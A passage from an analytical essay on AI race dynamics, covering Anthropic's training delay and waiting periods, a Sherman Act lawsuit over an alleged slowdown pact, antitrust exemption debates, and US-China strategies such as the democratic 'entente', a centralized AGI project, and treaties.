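The head of a frontier developer was now asking for mandatory testing with a power to block models, which is close to the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023.

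Anthropic also announced steps it is taking on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making AI more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from expanding the models' capabilities to safety and related work, that more than 100 other employees were following them, and that smaller experiments continued during the delay.

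Suppose a company finishes a frontier model every 120 days and uses each one to help build the next. A 14-day waiting period would leave the newest model available for capabilities research on 106 of those days, a 60-day wait on 60, and a 90-day wait on 30. If the company finished a model every 80 days instead, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of such research until after its successor had appeared. The rule would therefore constrain a company most when progress was fastest, which is when Amodei most wants people to keep up.

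But the company's staff could go on working in the meantime, with the help of older models. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", as Common Dreams reports. There is some recent evidence of acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, the 46 weeks left in a year after a complete six-week stop would produce as much progress as 92 weeks did before. Amodei calls the delay substantial compared with the gaps between American AI companies, which are rarely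 more than a few months, so six weeks can be a large part of a lead.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the delay, though. Tech Trenches points out that the company is the only source for the original and new dates, and that it will decide when its safety work is good enough for it to resume. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October, which listed the delay among the risks to investors. Because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, this makes the delay more credible, but it also makes it less of a new concession. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models in September and November, the second release coming ten days before its shares began trading.

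In the Chicago model, one firm's restraint makes its rivals more cautious only if they can rely on it. Embedded evaluators might provide proof of that restraint. But Mowshowitz complains on thezvi that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. If he is right, competition is leading companies to withhold some of the evidence they would need to trust one another.

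Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Amodei within hours. According to UA.News, they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Both men had signed the 2023 statement that superintelligence was part of the path technology was on, but they now thought people could choose how far to follow that path. They would still set the limit above human intelligence, so OpenAI had not given up superintelligence as a goal.

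### The lawsuit

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, forbids contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A company can slow its own development as much as it likes, but competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking the law, because an agreement to improve products more slowly resembles an agreement to make fewer of them.

Courts treat a few kinds of such agreements, including price fixing and bare restrictions on output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight think that which approach a court takes would decide a case about pacing, and that a safety justification would probably not save an agreement the court classed as a bare restriction. They advise companies that a court would see a joint investment in safety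 research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a joint decision to slow down.

One of the cases they cite shows that the law leaves little room for the argument that competition is unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider that defence, saying that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who say that racing leads to unsafe models make nearly the same argument.

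On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. The case, Buist v. Anthropic, is on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers, and the plaintiffs claim that a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want triple damages and an injunction.

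Without leaked emails or secret minutes, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman then said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs use Amodei's remark to show that the companies understood the legal risk, and they take OpenAI's statements as proof that the companies went ahead anyway. On their theory, a company's question about whether it may cooperate can be used as evidence against it.

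The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not claim that the danger is invented. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if companies control its safety through private agreements, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Critics of technocratic control make the same complaint about experts that the plaintiffs make about executives.

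The case has an obvious weakness, because the law forbids agreements and executives who praise an essay on social media have not clearly agreed to do anything. None of the public statements in the complaint commits a company to a figure for training compute or a date for its next model. But companies have to spend money defending even a weak case, and some may decide it is cheaper not to talk. The case had not got far by late October, when the plaintiffs were asking the judge not to let SpaceXAI leave the class action for arbitration, as Koenig (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360.

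### The request for an exemption

Amodei had described the waiver he wanted as narrow. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption from antitrust liability, which would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. He said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company.

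Other officials were friendlier but saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the other agency, the Justice Department, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies explained that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. A similar statement might cover flaws in AI models, but it would be a poor guide to agreements about pace, since the 2014 statement covered attacks and defences, not output or business plans. Agency guidance also could not stop subscribers from suing. The two agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral.

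Jonathan Kanter, who ran antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, made the strongest argument against an exemption. He said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". If he is right, a company that fears its own models can hold them back on its own. The July statement about competitive pressure implies the opposite, and Anthropic's record supports both views. In February it gave up its promise to pause alone, but in November it delayed a training run without other companies doing the same.

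A statute would avoid most of the legal problem, because companies can obey a law without agreeing on anything with their rivals. Amodei's November principles therefore carry much less legal risk than the shared limits he proposed in September. A voluntary pact with the government falls somewhere between the two. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei notes that its recommendations on evaluators resemble his own. No court can enforce the accord, and audits and controls affect how a company checks its work more than how fast it competes.

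### How much of the race the law explains

The Sherman Act makes competition between AI companies partly a legal requirement. No company has to enter the industry, and any company in it may slow down or leave on its own, but those that stay may not agree on a shared pace. This resembles the free market Polanyi described, which English administrators had to watch constantly to keep free. The Act is better evidence for the origin reading than general remarks about capitalism, because it is a dated, written law that courts enforce.

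The Sherman Act also supports the defenders' claim that the field does not treat competition as permanent. Congress wrote the Act and can amend it, as it did when it exempted labour unions and farmers' cooperatives. A lawyer who explains how companies might obtain an exemption does not regard their competition as natural.

The statute forbids one way out of the race but does not by itself cause companies to race, so neither side should overstate its importance. In the invented example with a 20 per cent chance of doom, an exemption would only let firms sign a pact that each had a reason to break. At 40 per cent, each firm needs only to be sure that the others will hold back, so a ban on agreements might be what keeps them racing. How much antitrust law contributes to the race therefore depends on how dangerous the companies believe AGI to be.

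Investors also push AI companies to compete, and would do so even without the Sherman Act, because they have invested large sums and will expect growth. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first three months of 2026, aicentral reports. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November.

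Amodei's essays are mixed evidence on the origin reading. In September he named antitrust law as an obstacle to cooperation, and his plan for shared standards depends on removing that obstacle, so he did more than mention incentives in passing. But he was explaining why companies cannot easily stop competing, not why they began. In November he based his argument for careful development on a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", one of which he helped to found.

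Amodei also hopes to make use of competition. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which it adopts responsible practices that its rivals then have to copy, and compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. His own example is more deliberate than that comparison suggests. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals will copy the speed as readily as the safety, and he doesn't think Anthropic's safety practices are good enough to justify the added speed.

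### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Smaller companies and some members of Congress share the objection Ferguson expressed in his remark about moats. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he says that companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption want barriers to entry to protect them from challengers. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that a few "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for such an important technology. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts in Washington.

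Whether a slowdown helps the leaders depends on what it slows. A waiting period that applies only to frontier models hurts the leader most, because everyone behind can keep working and catch up. Audits, tests and risk reports help the leaders, because they cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a company that earned $100 million, but only 0.1 per cent of the revenue of one that earned $50 billion. Shared safety thresholds are the most worrying case because, as aicentral points out, a company that helps set the threshold for a kind of model also influences whether and when a competitor's model can pass it.

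In September, Amodei proposed slowing down without "sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", a phrase that Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI rules out IPO this year* quotes. This wording helps his critics. It is hard to see how a company could slow down without giving up anything commercially unless its rivals slowed down at least as much. The need for rivals to slow down is also the best argument for an agreement, because companies that slow down equally keep their relative positions and each lose less than they would by slowing down alone.

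The companies answer that they don't want power to end up in a few hands. Altman named this as one of the two great dangers of AI, alongside the loss of human control, and said that no single laboratory or country should become too powerful. That rules out a monopoly, but not dominance by a group of four. Lehane saw no need for a waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to discuss safety, and a company that asks for no exemption cannot be using one to keep others out. In November Amodei added that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from being sued for the harm they do, a protection that a self-serving incumbent would want.

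Even if the objection is right, it gives little support to the permanence reading. A slowdown designed to protect the leaders would still change how companies compete, and Dziuda recommends fewer and better-supported competitors for safety reasons alone. But the objection does make the companies' support for such plans weaker evidence of what anyone in AI safety believes, as with Altman's support for licensing.

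### What Anthropic lobbies for

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Amodei's November essay very good and agreed with many of its proposals. But he wrote, in a post that Common Dreams reproduces, that Anthropic had supported exactly one federal bill, the draft it circulated in October, and that this bill "did not try to do" any of the sensible things in the essay. He concluded that the company's lobbying was consistent with a wish to race to recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible.

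The texts differ a good deal. The October draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of disaster. The November principles would stop a model that crossed a capability threshold until safety had caught up, even if nobody could prove a disaster was near. The draft would also override certain state laws on AI, whereas Amodei now says a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

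In October, Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable", comparing it with other companies' silence. By the end of November, he was comparing it with Amodei's promises and described it as a bill under which nobody could constrain Anthropic at all. Both judgments can be partly right, since a weak bill may still be the best on offer from the industry.

Bullock expects Anthropic to reply that the draft was a mistake, but he does not find this plausible. In the essay, Amodei says one of his top priorities will be to get as much of his five principles as possible passed into law. As a fair test, Bullock proposes that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicts that Anthropic will not support it.

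If he turns out to be right, critics will have good evidence that Anthropic's proposals were partly for show, but not that the company thinks competition is natural. A company that lobbies to weaken a law does so because it expects the law to change how the industry competes.

People in AI safety have also made some of the sharpest criticisms of Amodei's plan. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that regulators cannot approve models one by one when scientists cannot tell which will become dangerous. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Sanders and Casar answered the essay by renewing their call for a ban. Like them, Westover and Sheffield think the government could make companies stop, and they fault Amodei for asking so little of it.

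## Whether rivalry between states is treated as the fixed fact instead

The US government could merge every American AI company into one lab and then tell the lab to hurry because China might build AGI first. This would end competition among the American companies but not the race between countries. A critic could fairly say that such a plan treats competition as changeable only between companies.

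States can be rivals without racing, though. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals when they agreed to limit their missiles. Someone can expect the American and Chinese governments to distrust each other for decades and still think they could avoid a race to AGI. The charge therefore applies only to plans that take the race itself as given.

### A coalition that stays ahead

Dario Amodei made the best-known case for winning in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essay that Barkett analysed. Max Tegmark (2024), a physicist at MIT, quotes the key passage in *The Hopium Wars*. In the strategy, which Amodei and RAND call the "entente", a "coalition of democracies" would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. It would secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use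 AI to achieve military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that backed its strategy. As more countries joined, the adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than fighting a superior opponent. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up.

The case for the coalition rests on the fear that an authoritarian state that alone had AGI might dominate the world permanently, abolish free elections and entrench its control over everyone's lives. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that Amodei and Sam Altman both say a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI first. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. Anyone who accepts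 these premises will think it worse to slow down alone than to race.

Amodei hopes to end rivalry between states, so he does not treat it as permanent. But it would end when one side gave in, and the adversaries could choose only when to accept the coalition's terms. Until then, the coalition has to move fast, so any law that slowed American companies would look like help for China. By September 2026 he had shifted somewhat and was proposing to coordinate with China where possible while still preserving the American lead.

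### A single American project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the American government could reduce the dangers if it took over AGI development. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether the government should take over.

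Hastings-Woodhouse expects that the project's ultimate goal would be to reach AGI before America's adversaries. She agrees stopping autocratic states from using AI to dominate the world should be a key priority, but doubts racing is necessarily the way to do it. She wants the project's leaders to "retain the option" of giving up on building AGI quickly if they find strong evidence that nobody can do so safely.

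Several of her recommendations would make that option easier to use. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal power to refuse permission to train a new model. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. One team would develop ways to verify an international agreement, so they would be ready if diplomats needed them. Another would track adversaries' progress and could discover that nobody else was close.

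Hastings-Woodhouse also asks what the United States would do if it won. Its leaders would need a plan for using a decisive advantage without resorting to violence, taking away other countries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. She thinks this may be impossible, and that if it is, the leaders should put diplomacy ahead of winning.

Her project therefore starts by assuming a race but doesn't depend on the race continuing. The project might still be hard to stop in practice. If its budget and powers came from fear of China, many of its employees would have a reason to sustain that fear, and the board would have to overrule them.

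Merging companies could also reduce risk less than it seems if the remaining competitors fear each other more. In the simplest model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 run a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If one American and one Chinese project replaced them and enmity stayed at 0.5, the risk would fall to zero. But two governments that see each other as military threats might consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which would raise enmity to 1 and the risk to 50 per cent, only 10 percentage points lower than with five teams.

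### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the entente is a delusion. He distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from what he calls a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if democracies scaled up quickly, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would cut corners on safety.

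Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, the controllable systems that Aguirre also favours, under national safety standards. Developers could not deploy AGI until they had shown it was controllable. The standards would also cover the development of systems that might escape control. He wants numerical guarantees, like those for jet engines, whose failure rate is below 0.0001 per cent per hour.

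Governments could start setting AI safety standards without a treaty. Countries test aircraft to protect their own passengers, and Tegmark expects the same motive to work for AI. Once the United States and China each had standards, they would have reason to harmonise them and press other countries to adopt them.

This directly rejects the idea that states have to race, but it requires each government to believe that an uncontrolled AGI would harm whoever built it. A government that was confident it could control AGI would have no selfish reason to wait. According to Tegmark, Amodei accepts that AI could take over and disagrees only in predicting that the democracies will not lose control. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* suggested a deeper disagreement, about whether loss of control or lasting authoritarian rule is the greater danger. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is much more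 likely than a machine takeover could accept most of Tegmark's reasoning and still prefer the entente.

### What a race between states requires

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum test the case for racing by granting many of its premises. They define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI before others drive a country's decisions about advanced AI. They argue that the case for it usually relies on four assumptions:

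- Developers could build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
- Somebody else is racing already, or probably will.

They give several reasons to doubt the decisive advantage. A small lead might not be enough to dominate anyone, and a large one would be hard to keep. People generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, and only level five would protect a model against the most determined and best-funded state spies. A country that feared defeat could also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

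Advocates of racing can answer that AI systems might improve themselves so fast that a small lead became enormous. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that rapid self-improvement also makes people more likely to lose control, and a country gains no advantage from machines it cannot control. They also describe five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including misuse by its owner and a preventive war by a frightened rival. Aligning AI with its users' intentions directly addresses only one of the five.

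They summarise their argument with a series of payoffs for one of two states, where higher numbers are better:

| Step in the argument | Neither races | Only this state races | Both race | Only the other state races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the risks of racing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the gains from cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

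The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state does better by racing whatever the other does (4 is more than 3, and 2 is more than 0). The bottom row is a stag hunt like the one Landemore and Tang describe, because a state does better by making the same choice as the other, whether that is racing or holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the numbers to matter, but the numbers show which step matters most to their argument. In the third row, racing is at least as good as holding back whatever the other state does, and better if there is any chance that the other state races. In the bottom row, holding back is better if that chance is below two in three. Their case for restraint therefore depends heavily on how much the two states could gain by cooperating. It would be stronger if a race between two states were worse than letting the other side win, a possibility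 they mention but leave out of the table.

They also argue that a state can change what its opponent does. If the United States races, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to race to avoid domination. If the United States holds back, it can offer China an agreement, verify China's compliance, and punish violations with measures such as severe economic sanctions.

States could also deter each other from building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who wrote about natural selection among AIs, proposed a system called mutual assured AI malfunction with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in 2025. Each state would threaten to sabotage or attack any project that came close to superintelligence. The plan takes hostility between states for granted but uses it to stop the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether to recommend it, because better algorithms would eventually let developers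 work without large data centres, which are the easiest targets, and because an attack on a data centre could lead to nuclear war.

### Whether China is racing

The fourth assumption, that someone else is racing, is partly a question of fact. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI had begun. Governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers released many frontier models for anyone to download. States in a real race would probably have stopped this.

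They rely on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies risks from frontier AI, for their view of China. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investments showed that it was racing to build AGI. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that he calls the race a fiction because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies, and that many who promote the Chinese threat benefit from it through investments and looser regulation.

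Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the evidence in a 2025 article for The Wire China. Most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and its leaders had not made AGI a national target. The government's AI+ Initiative promotes the use of AI across the economy, to help China move away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, but they did see interest in safety. In February 2025 Chinese experts launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and in July Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance.

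If they are right, China's leaders have chosen a different use for AI, which would count against the view that competition leads every powerful state to the same goal. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki 2025, Union of Concerned Scientists) takes a similar view.

Some evidence points the other way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The investment could fit either a race to AGI or a plan to spread AI through the economy, but the travel warning suggests that talent was moving less freely than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has said openly that it wants to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*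 (2026) cites an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, disagrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh more directly. In June 2026 he described two "barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Alvin Graylin takes a middle position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He considers the competition with China real but questions the assumption that the first country to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage.

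The evidence from 2025 supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that China had no national programme to reach AGI first. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, because Chinese leaders have since watched American AI improve very quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, allows that China may not be racing but warns that it could feel compelled to race if the belief that there is a race becomes widespread.

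Ó hÉigeartaigh's work is also evidence on the origin reading, because his explanation of the race depends on who benefits from the belief in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a later paper he co-wrote, and describes companies promoting the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. OpenAI has argued that without access to copyrighted data, among other things, "America loses". Companies that benefit from this belief can still be right about the threat from China. But the belief can also protect competition between companies, since a company can oppose almost any regulation by warning that China will not wait.

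### A race without a finish line

Even if both governments want to lead in AI, neither can necessarily win. Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, a Lawfare article, that "race" is the wrong word. The race to the Moon ended when somebody landed there, but military AI has no such endpoint. The only lasting way to win would be to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. They think politicians who want any of these should admit it.

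They also argue that a leader helps its rivals advance. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

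This weakens a common argument against slowing down. If Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, a slowdown in American development would probably slow them somewhat too. But Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in advanced lithography, which is used to make the best AI chips. They also concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, though they think it would be extraordinarily reckless to deploy it before anyone knew how to align it.

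Arbel and Tokson describe a race that could become real through countries' reactions to each other, rather than one that is natural. When one country speeds up to protect itself, the other sees a threat and speeds up too, and each takes the other's spending as proof that it was right. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Arbel and Tokson expect ordinary competition to continue without the idea of a race, and they think an American lead is worth having. But they say that people can see options such as pacing and international agreements again once they stop asking who will finish first.

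### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials have begun to negotiate about AI, but not about how fast to develop it. Their teams discussed AI before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

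If AI agents from an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, officials in Washington could use a communication channel to tell Beijing that it was not an attack. But the two sides still had to decide what counts as an incident and who would answer the call, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

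Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. He added that American laboratories still needed to stay ahead. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), quotes no such agreement but reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

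Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Washington still allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but second-tier chip. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites such sales as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. The new restrictions are more consistent with racing, so American policy fits neither an all-out race nor a decision to stop racing. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

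These talks show that rivals can agree on rules while they compete, which is all that most treaty proposals require. They provide little evidence that either government would accept a limit on computing power, and nothing in the published agreements would stop a training run or slow a laboratory down.

### Which plans keep the race between states

| Plan | Competition between companies | Race between states |
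|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition of 2024 | May continue | Taken as given until the democracies win |
| The commission's Manhattan-type programme | The government takes a central role | Taken as given |
| A central project with Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards | Ends within the United States | The likely aim, but leaders may abandon it |
| Mutual assured AI malfunction | Limited by threats against advanced projects | Prevented, though hostility remains |
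| Tegmark's national standards | Continues, but only over systems that meet the standards | Each state stops in its own interest |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Limited by law | Stopped by agreement |

Amodei's coalition and the commission's programme assume that competition is inevitable between states rather than between companies. A defender of the field who cites either proposal shows only that governments can reorganise their own industries. Hastings-Woodhouse starts from the same assumption but gives the project's leaders several ways to drop it. Mutual assured AI malfunction assumes that states will remain hostile but can choose not to race.

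Scher and colleagues and Tegmark reject the idea that a race is inevitable at both levels. So do Aguirre, Miotti and the AI Futures Project, whose plans all seek an agreement with China. The most detailed plans to restrain companies therefore mostly include the rival state too. The critics' charge still applies to plans for racing China, whose advocates include company executives, an advisory commission and some people with a background in AI safety.
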